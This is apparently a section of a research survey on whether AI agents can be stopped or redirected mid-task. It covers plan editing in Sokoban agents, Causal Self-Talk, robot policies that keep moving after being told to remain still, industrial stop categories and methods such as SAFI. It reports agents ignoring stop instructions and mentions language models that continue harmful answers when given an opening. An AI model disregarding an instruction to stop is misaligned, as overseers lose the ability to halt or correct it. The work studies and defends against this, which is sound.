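Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's own vector to the memory at a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ

The edit raises the probe's score for k by wₖ · wₖ regardless of what the rest of the network does, so the evidence has to come from what the agent does next, not from a changed reading at that square.

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk either a short way or a long way to the boxes, and rotated and reflected them to make 200. Without intervention, the agent took the short way. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short path. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path until the agent reached it. Another 200 levels offered a short and a long route for a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.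 As a control, the researchers repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success rates varied widely. With only two routes available, anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent down the other. The clearest result is therefore for box routes in the third layer, where the probe's vectors worked four times in five and random vectors almost never did.

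In another 200 levels, the agent failed every one unless it could wait first. Edits that steered it into the corridor, or toward pushing the blocking box aside, let it solve levels without waiting. This is good evidence that the edits act on the plan, since merely disturbing the network would probably not make the agent play better.

The researchers also found preliminary signs of planning in other agents, including one with no memory between moves. That network builds a plan across its layers and must rebuild it at every step. Even a policy without memory can therefore compute a plan many moves ahead.

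### Harder tests

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar agent on difficult standard levels instead of specially designed ones. They changed the direction at a single square and checked whether the agent's next action there changed to match. Some alternative directions would have made the level unsolvable, so they also reported a best case, which counts a success if any of the three other directions worked.

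| What the probe reads | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe could read the next box about as well as it could read the agent's direction, but editing either had little effect. The network might not use this information, or the edits might have missed the part of the memory that matters.

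For the agent's direction, the second explanation was at least partly right. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the memory by hand instead of using probes. A channel is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, taken across the whole board. They found that 59 channels hold the plan. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

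Directly editing these channels changed the agent's direction 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits with probe vectors. The study concludes that the probes had found "a predictive, not causal representation". That conclusion is a little strong, because edits with probe vectors often work. The probes had picked up the plan along with other activity that only correlates with it.

Edits to the channels that pass the next move to the output worked most often, 99.7% of the time. These edits do little more than an ordinary override, which could replace the same move from outside without requiring any understanding of the network. Edits further from the output, to the planned routes of boxes, worked 86.3% of the time.

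The researchers disagree about whether the agent really searches. Bush and colleagues think its method resembles a search from both ends at once. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns a value to each competing plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search explicitly. The later study found something closer to a comparison, in which obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and weaken it, and rival directions at a square suppress each other until one dominates. All three studies found a plan that exists in advance and drives behaviour, which matters more for interrupting the agent than whether it searches. The studies are not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three and they focus on the same kind of network, but the 2025 results also held in four separately trained networks.

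### Readable plans and self-accessible plans

An observer with the right tools can read and edit this agent's plan. The agent's only outputs are a move and an estimate of future reward, so it cannot report where it is taking a box. It drops a route if an obstacle makes the route fail, but it cannot drop one on request. The plan is an implicit representation, like a typist's knowledge of which hand types which letter.

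The version of the agent in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study has no action for standing still, and it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Its plan was less accurate when these circles began (an F1 of 51%) than at the same point in other episodes (68%). Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles, so it apparently delays when its plan is not ready. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theoretical account of such behaviour, in which thinking emerges because changing its own internal state helps an agent choose better actions.

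The state of the plan therefore affects both which route the agent chooses and whether it proceeds with the task. Proust's account of metacognition fits this well. A cue such as conflict between two routes could delay the agent without the network representing *that it has* a plan. But the delay still serves to solve the same puzzle, and it ends when the plan is good enough, regardless of what anyone else wants.

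### Causal Self-Talk

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* was an early attempt to build an agent that can use its own descriptions of its internal state. The usual approach is to attach a decoder, which translates the agent's memory into a readable message. A decoder has the same weakness as a probe, because the message may describe information that the agent never uses. Feeding the message back to the agent does not solve the problem. If mₜ is the memory, zₜ the message and xₜ₊₁ the next observation, the memory then updates as

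mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ).

Everything in the message zₜ came from the memory mₜ, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the message. To make the agent use it, the researchers sometimes replaced mₜ during training with m₀, the memory from the start of the episode, but kept the current message. The agent then had to rely on the message for whatever it had learned since the episode began. One version rewarded the agent for doing well after the reset. Another trained it to act as it would have acted without the reset, and a third trained it to reconstruct the lost memory.

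The test took place in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing a duck. Every duck had a nonsense name, which the agent could read only by entering the room and looking. The agent had to collect the duck it was told to. The names usually stayed in the same rooms from one trial to the next, so remembering them helped. The message listed which room each name was in.

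The researchers then inserted false messages and watched where the agent went. A plain decoder cannot affect behaviour, and feeding its output back to the agent had only a tiny effect. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk made the agent go to the room named in the false message much more often. When the message was a sentence instead of a simple code, the effect was weaker, and the version that reconstructed memory hardly worked.

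This agent can use a message describing its own state, but the message expresses a belief about ducks and rooms, not a goal or a plan. The researchers left goals and plans for future work. Changing the message also required resetting the agent's memory to the start of the episode, so the message had to contain everything the agent needed. That is feasible with four ducks but unrealistic for a robot halfway through clearing a table. The researchers also didn't train the agent to abandon its task. An agent that could do so would need messages about its current activity, such as "taking the bottle to the rack", and training in which changing or deleting the message changed or ended that activity.

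### Could an operator stop an agent by editing its plan?

The Sokoban experiments show that people can redirect a small agent with no self-model by editing its activations. The network in the 2024 study has about 1.3 million parameters. Unlike a cut-off switch, plan editing could in principle send an agent somewhere it can safely stay. For example, an operator might change where a robot arm is taking the bottle, so that the arm sets it on the table instead of freezing in mid-air.

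But redirecting an agent is different from stopping it. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, an edit succeeded only if the agent still solved the puzzle, so successful edits changed the means and left the goal alone. Taufeeque and colleagues found that edits that would have made the puzzle unsolvable tended to fail. They suspect this is partly because each edit changed only one square, which left the rest of the memory contradicting it. Stopping the agent always prevents it from finishing the task, so edits meant to stop it may also tend to fail. A fair test would use an agent that can stand still and try to make it abandon a level it could still win.

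A reliable stop would also have to last. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, the network usually worked out a better one and followed it. An operator would therefore have to keep editing at every step, or find and change whatever makes the network plan towards the targets. The operator would also need to find the right edit strength before an emergency. Bush and colleagues found that weak edits did little, while strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range and worked less often.

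Finally, an operator has to find the plan before editing it. This is unusually easy in Sokoban because the policy's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers could guess what each square would represent. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, their first guess failed, and they found a readable plan only after limiting the prediction to the next 16 steps. A robot arm has no such grid, and its operator would have to repeat the search after any retraining that moved the representation.

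Even a perfect edit would be an override that acts on the plan instead of the motors. The Sokoban agent would not be complying with a request to stop, because its only input is the board and it cannot receive requests.

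## Does a robot policy stop when it is told to?

The Sokoban agent cannot receive requests, but a vision-language-action model can, because it takes an instruction as input. A person can replace "put the bowl on the plate" with "remain still" while the arm is moving. When researchers did this in 2026, the arm usually kept going. These models commit to short sequences of movements, which delays any response by a fraction of a second, but the arms kept moving for much longer.

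### From an instruction to a movement

A typical vision-language-action model has a backbone and an action expert. The backbone, a network already trained on images and text, processes the camera images and the instruction. The action expert turns the backbone's output into movements. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, the action expert starts with random numbers and adjusts them in about ten steps until they form an action chunk.

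These models learn by imitating recordings, each of which begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed the task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* notes that some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The training data then contain no example of someone asking the robot to hold still. The model nevertheless produces a chunk of actions for every input, including an empty instruction.

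*FutureRTC* (2026) describes action chunking as the standard approach in these models. The number of actions the robot carries out before looking again is a compromise. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) explain in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that carrying out many actions makes the robot slow to respond to new information, while carrying out only a few can make it jerky, because one chunk may lead over an obstacle and the next under it.

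*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a robot takes to respond to a sudden event. Let L be the time the model needs to compute a chunk of actions and E the time the robot spends carrying it out. If the robot pauses while the model computes, the response time is equally likely to fall anywhere between L and 2L + E, depending on when in the cycle the event happens. If the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving, the range is L to L + E.

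Suppose the robot carries out eight actions at a time, at 20 actions per second, and the model needs 0.1 seconds to compute a chunk. Then E = 8/20 = 0.4 seconds. A robot that pauses takes between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds to respond to "stop", or 0.35 on average. One that doesn't pause takes between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, or 0.3 on average. At 20 centimetres per second, an arm that doesn't pause could travel up to 10 centimetres before responding. If it carried out 50 actions at a time, it could take up to 2.6 seconds to respond.

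Some methods for smoothing movement could make stopping harder. Black and colleagues compute each new chunk so that it agrees with the rest of the old one, strongly at first, then less and less. This let their robot light a match despite long computing delays. But if the new instruction were "stop", the same method would pull the new chunk towards the movement it was supposed to end. They did not test this case.

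Engineers can avoid most of the delay by deleting the leftover actions as soon as a stop request arrives, leaving only the computing time L. Lu and colleagues shorten L by computing the first action of a chunk in one step instead of ten.

### When cutting a behaviour short pays

One might worry that a multi-step behaviour is only worth starting if the agent finishes it. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that, under one condition, cutting it short cannot lower the expected reward. They consider an agent that chooses among behaviours, each with its own policy and a rule for when it ends. For a state s and a behaviour o that is under way, the agent compares two values:

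- Q(s, o) is the expected reward if it continues o to its end and then chooses as usual.
- V(s) is the expected reward if it drops o and chooses again now.

If the agent interrupts o only where Q(s, o) < V(s), its expected reward from every state is at least as high as if it had always finished. It is strictly higher from any state where such an interruption might occur. The proof first considers a single interruption. Nothing changes before it, and when it happens the agent gives up an expected reward of Q(s, o) for the higher V(s). The same argument then applies to each later choice.

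In one example, a simulated agent crosses a space by heading for a series of landmarks. It needs 600 steps if it goes all the way to each landmark and 474 if it may turn towards the next one early. The best possible route takes 425.

The theorem also covers behaviours whose next step depends on how long they have been running, as in an action chunk. But it applies only when switching is better than continuing according to the agent's own values. If a person says "stop" when finishing the task would earn a reward of 1 and holding still would earn nothing, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent can stop without losing reward. A policy trained purely by imitation also has no Q or V to compare, so it would need some other way to determine that it should stop.

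### Moving without a task

At a minimum, a robot should hold still when nobody has given it a task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* tested this in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers ran six trained policies from the same 200 starting arrangements and changed only the instruction. A policy counted as holding still if the arm touched nothing, completed nothing and moved less than 5 centimetres. Without a safeguard, none of the policies held still in any episode, whether or not the instruction was empty.

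The table shows how often each policy completed one of the ten tasks when the instruction did not specify any.

| Policy | Empty instruction | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, trained by the researchers | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, official version | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
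| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

SmolVLA still moved, despite its low figures. With an empty instruction, its gripper went to the stove in 198 of the 200 episodes. Each policy had one or two tasks it did most often, and these differed between policies even though the kitchen was the same. For example, π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, while the official GR00T most often put it on top of the cabinet.

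The instruction determined which task the two GR00T policies did, but not whether they did anything. When the instruction named a different task from the one each arrangement came from, they completed the named task in 92% and 96% of episodes. When given an impossible instruction, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", they never held still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

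### Three ways to keep the robot from starting

The simplest safeguard is to block the robot's movements whenever there is no command. For π0.5, this would have prevented the 188 tasks it completed with an empty instruction, but not the 180 it completed after "do something" or the 173 after "xxx", because the block doesn't check whether the command asks for anything the robot can do. Even the command "stop" would unblock the robot's movements. The block also checks only once, when the command arrives, and the policy then acts for the rest of the episode.

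The researchers also tried a gate that compares the action chunk for the given instruction with the chunk for an empty instruction before the robot moves. If the chunks differ no more than random variation would explain, the gate holds the arm still. In five of the six policies, it held the arm in at least 96% of the episodes without a task and wrongly held it in at most 5% of those with one. But with π0.5, it blocked 22% of the real instructions and let 34% of the "xxx" episodes through.

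The gate is an override, although the policy's own outputs trigger it. To make the policy itself comply, the researchers trained GR00T to hold still by replacing the instruction in 15% of the training samples with an empty, neutral or random one and setting the correct action to no movement. They trained it three times with different random seeds. The resulting policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", and almost never touched anything.

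However, they did not reliably hold still. Depending on the input, one policy stayed within 5 centimetres in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, but the other two did so in only 1% to 57% and 25% to 81%. Small movements added up until the arm drifted too far. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, such as a banana, all three policies started moving every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. The researchers conclude that training had taught the policies to recognise the surface features of a non-task, but not to judge whether a task is possible.

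The gate was more reliable than this training on the same GR00T model, keeping the arm still in at least 98.5% of episodes without a task. The researchers did not try the training on the other models, so it is unclear whether it would do better than the gate on π0.5. But the gate works only at the beginning of a task, because once a task is well under way, changing the instruction hardly changes what the policy does next. On the first camera image, GR00T's chunks for two different instructions were too similar for the gate to tell apart in 11.1% of comparisons. By step 75, when the robot had usually touched something, they were too similar in 94.6%.

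### Telling a moving arm to remain still

*DERAIL* (2026) tested whether a policy can stop partway through a task. It first trained a model called OpenVLA-OFT further on the instruction "remain still", using 100 short recordings in which the arm did not move and 50 ordinary demonstrations so that the model would not forget its tasks.

They then had the robot begin each of ten kitchen tasks and changed the instruction to "remain still" after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps, for a total of 50 runs. When the instruction changed, they deleted the remaining actions in the current chunk and had the policy compute a new chunk. They observed the arm for another 100 steps, or five seconds at 20 steps per second.

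| Time since "remain still" | Average distance travelled | Average distance from where it should have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 7.85 cm | 7.07 cm |
| 50 steps | 20.44 cm | 12.68 cm |
| 100 steps | 41.29 cm | 23.20 cm |

After 100 steps, the arm was more than 10 centimetres from the stopping point in every run. Leftover actions could not have caused this, because the researchers had deleted them, and trembling on the spot would not have moved the arm that far.

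All 50 runs in the test began with a task, so they do not show whether this policy would have obeyed "remain still" from the start. If it would have, being partway through a task caused the failure; otherwise, the extra training had not worked.

A version without the extra training shows more clearly how a task can continue without an instruction. The researchers let it take 25 steps towards opening a drawer, putting cream cheese in a bowl or turning on a stove, and then changed the instruction to "remain still". It still completed the original task in 98%, 90% and 100% of trials, respectively. Moving the gripper up to 3 centimetres off course at the moment of the change made little difference.

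### What the scene tells the policy

The researchers attribute this to the demonstrations, where the scene alone predicts the rest of the movement. A gripper close to a bowl, for example, almost always goes on to grasp it, so the policy learns to make the movement that usually follows a given scene. The researchers call this tendency a trajectory prior.

To find out which part of the camera image matters, they gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction "remain still" when the gripper was already approaching a bowl. With normal images, it lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. When they masked everything except the robot and the bowl, it still did so in 17. It never lifted the bowl when they hid the robot from the main camera and froze the image from the wrist camera. The gripper's position relative to the bowl therefore seems to matter more than the rest of the kitchen. However, freezing the wrist image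 also deprives the policy of feedback about its own movement, which could help explain why it didn't lift the bowl.

Another experiment rules out memory of the old instruction as the explanation. A simulated arm started partway along the path to one object, and the policy received a single instruction, to do something with another object. When the arm started far along the path, π0.5 completed the requested task in only 0.8% of trials. The arm behaved as if it were carrying out a task with the first object, though the policy had never been given one. This is what one would expect if the unfinished task is stored in the scene and not in the policy.

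Liu and colleagues compare robot policies to language models that normally refuse a harmful request but continue a harmful answer if someone supplies its opening. In their stove experiment, the policies that finished the task after taking over midway also finished it in nearly all episodes when they took over early.

### Steering away from the old task

*DERAIL*'s remedy uses the small influence that the instruction still has. At each decision, the method compares the gripper's position with recordings of all the tasks to find those that might be pulling it off course. It then asks the policy for two actions from the same camera image, one for the new instruction and one for the interfering task, and exaggerates the difference:

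corrected action = new action + w × (new action − interfering action)

The weight w grows as the gripper gets closer to the recorded path of the interfering task, up to 0.6 in the simulations. If several tasks interfere, the method adds a correction for each.

Suppose the instruction changes from the red block to the blue one. The policy's action for "blue" moves the arm 0.1 units towards the blue block, and its action for "red" moves it 0.1 units the other way. The two actions differ by 0.2 units, so with w = 0.6 the corrected movement is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22 units towards the blue block.

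The researchers tested the method in a simulation where the arm starts partway towards one object and has to deal with another. The table gives the success rates for π0.5.

| Progress towards the wrong object | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 23.3% | 77.1% |
| Middle | 5.8% | 54.6% |
| Late | 0.8% | 14.2% |

On a real arm controlled by an earlier model, π0, steering raised the number of successful switches from 22 to 52 out of 80. The method needs no further training, but it increased π0's computing time per decision by about half in simulation. It helps least when the old task is nearly complete, because by then the two actions may be almost identical, leaving little difference to exaggerate.

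The researchers tested steering only for switches to another task, and it would probably work less well for stopping. Suppose the instruction "remain still" halves the old movement, from 1 unit to 0.5. With w = 0.6, the corrected movement is 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.2 units, so the arm slows down but does not stop. Operators also don't need to work out a direction just to halt the arm, because the controller can use an ordinary override to replace the policy's output with zero movement. What then happens to a held object is a separate problem.

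### Too little data, weak language or no representation?

There are three possible reasons these policies do not stop. They may have seen too few examples of stopping, the instruction may have too little influence on their actions, or they may have no representation of their current task.

*DERAIL*'s stop test narrows the first explanation but doesn't rule it out. The policy had examples of "remain still", so a complete lack of them cannot be the reason. But 100 recordings of 20 steps make only 2,000 steps, and the gripper stayed open in all of them, so none showed an arm holding something. More relevant examples might have worked better. After π0.5 was trained on runs in which steering had helped it leave the old task and succeed at the new one, its success at early switches without steering rose from 23.3% to 57.1%. Its success at switches later than those in its training also rose, from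 5.8% to 23.8%. These examples were about changing tasks, not stopping, but they show that training can weaken the scene's influence on the policy.

There is good evidence that language has a weak influence on what robot policies do. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, instructed four policies to pick up a different object from the one that usually went with a scene. The policies went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13%. Linear probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in the two policies where they were used, so the information was still in the network. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the probes were applied to the part of the network that processes the instruction's words.

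*DERAIL* traced the information further through π0.5 by measuring how much the network's activations differed between four instructions, first while the gripper was approaching a bottle and again when it was close. The later differences were still 90% to 95% as large as the earlier ones in the backbone, but only 16% to 19% as large in the action expert. The instruction therefore reaches the network but has little effect on the movement. The detailed tracing covered only eight moments, and neither group showed that changing these activations would make the robot obey.

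The training data can cause a policy's weak use of language, so this explanation doesn't really compete with the first. Jiang and colleagues used scenes in which each arrangement of objects has one target, so a policy can learn the task without using the words. In these scenes, GR00T N1.7 went for the requested object in 1.3% of trials. In the kitchen, where the same arrangement serves ten tasks and only the words distinguish them, the official GR00T N1.7 completed the requested task in 96% of episodes. The policy learned to use language when the data made it necessary, at least at the start of a task. Ordinary demonstrations never make it necessary halfway through, because the instruction does not change.

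The third explanation matters most for the representation thesis, but these experiments hardly test it. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* holds that a policy should generate an explicit representation of what it is about to do and whether to start now, and that its actions should follow from that representation. The paper presents this as a requirement it adopts, not as a result. The probes don't settle the matter either. They show that a policy represents the task in its instruction, but an arm that continues towards the bowl after someone has said "stove" is doing a different task. Neither study looked for a representation of the task that the arm was actually doing.

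To distinguish this explanation from the other two, researchers could train two policies on the same examples of stopping, taken from all stages of several tasks, and give only one of them an explicit and usable record of its current task. They could then tell both to stop halfway through tasks for which neither had seen examples of stopping. If the policy with the record stopped more often, the difference would be due to the record, since both policies had the same training data.

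## What does it take to stop safely in the middle of a task?

A robot stopped while holding a bottle will drop it if the gripper opens, and a walking robot will fall if it loses power. Designers therefore have to choose what state the robot should end up in and find a way to get it there from whatever it is doing.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes them roughly as follows.

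| Category | What happens | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Off |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control | On |

The equipment maker Schneider Electric calls a category 0 stop uncontrolled because the motors no longer have power to slow the machine down. Many industrial arms have brakes that clamp the joints when the power goes off, so the arm stays roughly where it was. But the arm may drop a bottle it is holding if its gripper needs power to grip.

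An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, the choice between them depends on a risk assessment, and the emergency stop must override every other function in every mode. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 when there is danger, presumably because a machine that still has power could move again if its controller failed. For milder problems, leaving the power on has advantages. Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* describes a "soft" stop that brakes the robot quickly but leaves its motors on, which keeps the axes from sagging and lets the robot resume without powering up its motors again.

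All three categories are overrides.

### Robots that have to balance

A category 0 stop is a poor choice for a robot that has to balance. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* gives operators of its legged robot two ways to stop it. One cuts motor power immediately, and the other, which is close to category 1, has the robot try to stop and sit down before the power goes off. The company's *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop and recommends the gentler stop where possible.

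A humanoid has further to fall than a shorter robot. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average current model at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If one fails badly, it could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that humanoids should slow down, change route or pause, depending on the situation, instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop.

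A balancing robot has to keep correcting its posture even when it stands still. If a learned policy makes those corrections, an override that blocks all the policy's actions will make the robot fall over. The override has to let the policy keep balancing the robot, or pass that job to another controller, while it blocks everything else. Sitting down may be safe on a flat floor, but it may not be on a staircase.

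Safety standards do not yet fully cover these robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for industrial robots, has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops, for holding position, and for loss of power, but it excludes the hazards of mobility and any use where the public has access. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address robots that actively control their own stability.

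ISO is preparing a standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, and it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A new edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which covers robots that serve people at home or at work, was also in the approval phase in June 2026.

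### Taking over a task that is already under way

A robot arm bolted to a table can still end a task badly, even though it cannot fall over. Liu and colleagues studied this in simulation with the model OpenVLA-OFT. For each of 11 tasks, such as placing a wine bottle on a rack, they trained policies to suppress that task while keeping the ability to do others.

In each test, as in the earlier stove example, a suppressing policy took over from the original one partway through the forbidden task. Early takeovers came ten steps after the first command to close the gripper, and mid-task takeovers came halfway between that point and completion. The new policy always started with a fresh action chunk.

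In this test, the instruction still named the forbidden task, and training had to stop the policy from carrying it out. *DERAIL* instead tested an instruction to remain still, after which the arm kept moving.

The table compares the original policy with four existing methods and with SAFI, Liu and colleagues' proposed method. The first three columns of figures describe what happened after a takeover. The last column gives the success rate on permitted tasks that started normally. All figures are averages over three sets of tasks.

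| Policy | Completed forbidden task | Physical incident | Commands at the limit | Completed permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 95.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| NPO-RT | 31.9% | 19.9% | 46.9% | 95.9% |
| RMU | 50.6% | 14.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Refusal training | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 87.8% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

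A physical incident means an object fell. The measure is imperfect because some of the original policy's incidents happened while it was successfully delivering an object to a basket. "Commands at the limit" counts episodes in which the policy often commanded the largest movement the controller allows.

A test that starts every task from the beginning would have missed much of the problem. A policy trained with NPO-RT to disfavour the forbidden actions completed the forbidden task in about 1.5% of episodes when it ran from the start, but in 31.9% after a takeover.

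Gradient ascent shows what can happen when training specifies only what the robot should not do. It pushes the policy's actions away from those in the demonstrations, and a violent movement achieves this as well as a gentle one. The resulting policy commanded extreme movements in every episode and lost all its permitted skills.

Refusal training does specify an alternative, which is to return the arm to its home position. The refusal-trained policy's average combines two very different failures. It was one of the policies that went on to turn on the stove after nearly every takeover. In the bottle task, it never placed the bottle on the rack, but 65% of mid-task takeovers had a physical incident.

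The training examples may explain the stove result. In the stove examples, the arm turned back before it made contact, typically at an earlier stage than the mid-task takeovers. In the object-placing examples, it typically turned back at a later stage. The policy may therefore have had no example of leaving a stove it had already begun to turn on.

### Teaching the arm to hold

SAFI, short for State-Aware Fallback Imitation, teaches the robot to hold still at every stage of a forbidden task. It starts from ordinary recordings of that task. Each recorded action has seven numbers, six for arm movement and one for the gripper, and the policy outputs eight actions at a time. SAFI keeps the images and the instruction but changes the actions the policy learns. It sets the six arm numbers to values that mean "no movement" and repeats the first gripper command across all eight actions, so a gripper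 that had closed on a bottle stays closed.

"No movement" is not simply a row of zeros, because the network works with rescaled numbers. If q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded movements along some axis, the number for no movement is

h = 2 × (0 − q₀₁) / (q₉₉ − q₀₁) − 1.

If these percentiles are −0.2 and 0.6, then h = 2 × 0.2 / 0.8 − 1 = −0.5. A target of 0 would command a movement of 0.2 at every step, and the arm would drift away with the bottle.

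Training minimizes the sum of two errors, one on the holding examples and the other on ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks. The researchers removed each part in turn on two of the three sets of tasks. The policy completed the forbidden task after nearly every takeover when trained without the holding examples, and without the ordinary demonstrations it completed no permitted task. The full training took about 12 minutes for each forbidden task.

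Another experiment varied which stages of the task the holding examples came from. When all the examples came from before the gripper closed, the policies still suppressed the forbidden task from the start, but after a takeover they completed it in 100% of episodes in one set of tasks and 98.7% in the other. When the researchers spread the same number of examples over the whole task, the rate was 0.6% in both sets.

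This is strong evidence that too little relevant data can cause a failure to stop. Changing the examples removed almost all the failures, even though the researchers did not add a record of the current task or any other self-model. However, they tested each policy on a task for which it had holding examples. The representation thesis predicts trouble with unfamiliar tasks, which this experiment did not include.

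### How good is the hold?

In the two sets of tasks where the robot was holding an object, SAFI let the object move 3.1 centimetres on average by the end of the test, and the gripper was still touching it in 97.3% of episodes. A scripted hold, which commands no movement, let it move about 1.3 centimetres.

The learned hold also weakened with time. When the researchers extended the mid-task test from 220 actions to 440 in one set of four tasks, the share of episodes in which SAFI completed the forbidden task rose from 6.9% to 9.4%. All these failures came from one task, in which the bowl started between a plate and a small dish. In that task, the rate rose from 27.5% to 37.5%, and by the end the gripper was touching the bowl in only 32.5% of episodes. The scripted hold kept its grip in every episode and never completed a task.

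So if an operator can use an override, commanding the arm to hold still seems safer than relying on a policy that has learned to hold still. But the comparison favours the scripted hold, because Liu and colleagues included only tasks on which it had already worked.

Their results come from one model in simulation, with a single random seed for training. The method also teaches only one response, holding still, but an arm that does this while pouring wine will keep pouring. They point out that an unstable object, or contact that has already begun, may call for a controlled movement such as setting the object down or withdrawing.

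SAFI also makes the prohibition permanent. A policy trained this way holds still whenever the instruction names the forbidden task, but someone who tells a robot to stop usually wants it to be able to do the task again later. To make the policy stop on request, a designer could pair the holding examples with the word "stop" and keep the ordinary actions for the original instruction, though the study did not test this.

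### Goals with clean-up routines

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in software agents that store their goals explicitly. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps a list of beliefs about the world, a set of goals, and a library of human-written plans for achieving them. It chooses a plan for each goal, and a plan can create further goals that need their own plans.

*Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) lets each plan include a clean-up routine, called an abort-method. In its example, Alice is writing a conference paper with help from a software assistant called CALO. CALO has reserved a paper number in her company's registry and asked her manager for clearance to publish. Alice then learns that she cannot attend the conference and tells CALO to abort the task. If CALO dropped the goal without cleaning up, the number would stay reserved and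 the manager might keep reviewing a paper that nobody would submit.

CALO instead works through the plans that are still running:

1. It aborts the clearance plan, whose abort-method cancels the request to the manager.
2. When nothing below the main plan is still running, it runs that plan's abort-method, which cancels the paper number.
3. It drops the goal, without looking for another plan to achieve it.

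The rule behind this order is short. A plan v stops and runs its abort-method when

sa(v) ∧ nac(v)

is true. Here sa(v) means that v, or some plan above it, has to abort, and nac(v) means that v has no active plans below it. The command to abort can therefore arrive at any moment, and the clean-up still happens from the bottom up.

An agent can clean up without undoing what it did. CALO cannot unsend its request, but it can send another message to cancel the request. Thangarajah and colleagues call this forward recovery. It also suits robots, since an arm that has poured wine cannot return it to the bottle but can turn the bottle upright.

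### Suspending and resuming

If Alice only wants a break, CALO should suspend the task. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) describes an agent that first pauses the task and everything below it, then decides what to do with each part. It works from the top down because a plan's suspend routine may abort some of the plans below it or let them finish. An action that has already begun runs to its end, much as a robot may finish an action chunk before it responds.

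The agent also stores a condition for reconsidering the task, such as the arrival of more funding. When that condition becomes true, the agent resumes the task by default, but a programmer can have it decide again instead. Before continuing a plan, the agent checks whether the conditions the plan needs while running still hold. For example, if the website session in which CALO was entering Alice's details has expired, CALO would by default abandon that plan and look for another, but a resume routine can open a new session and start the plan again.

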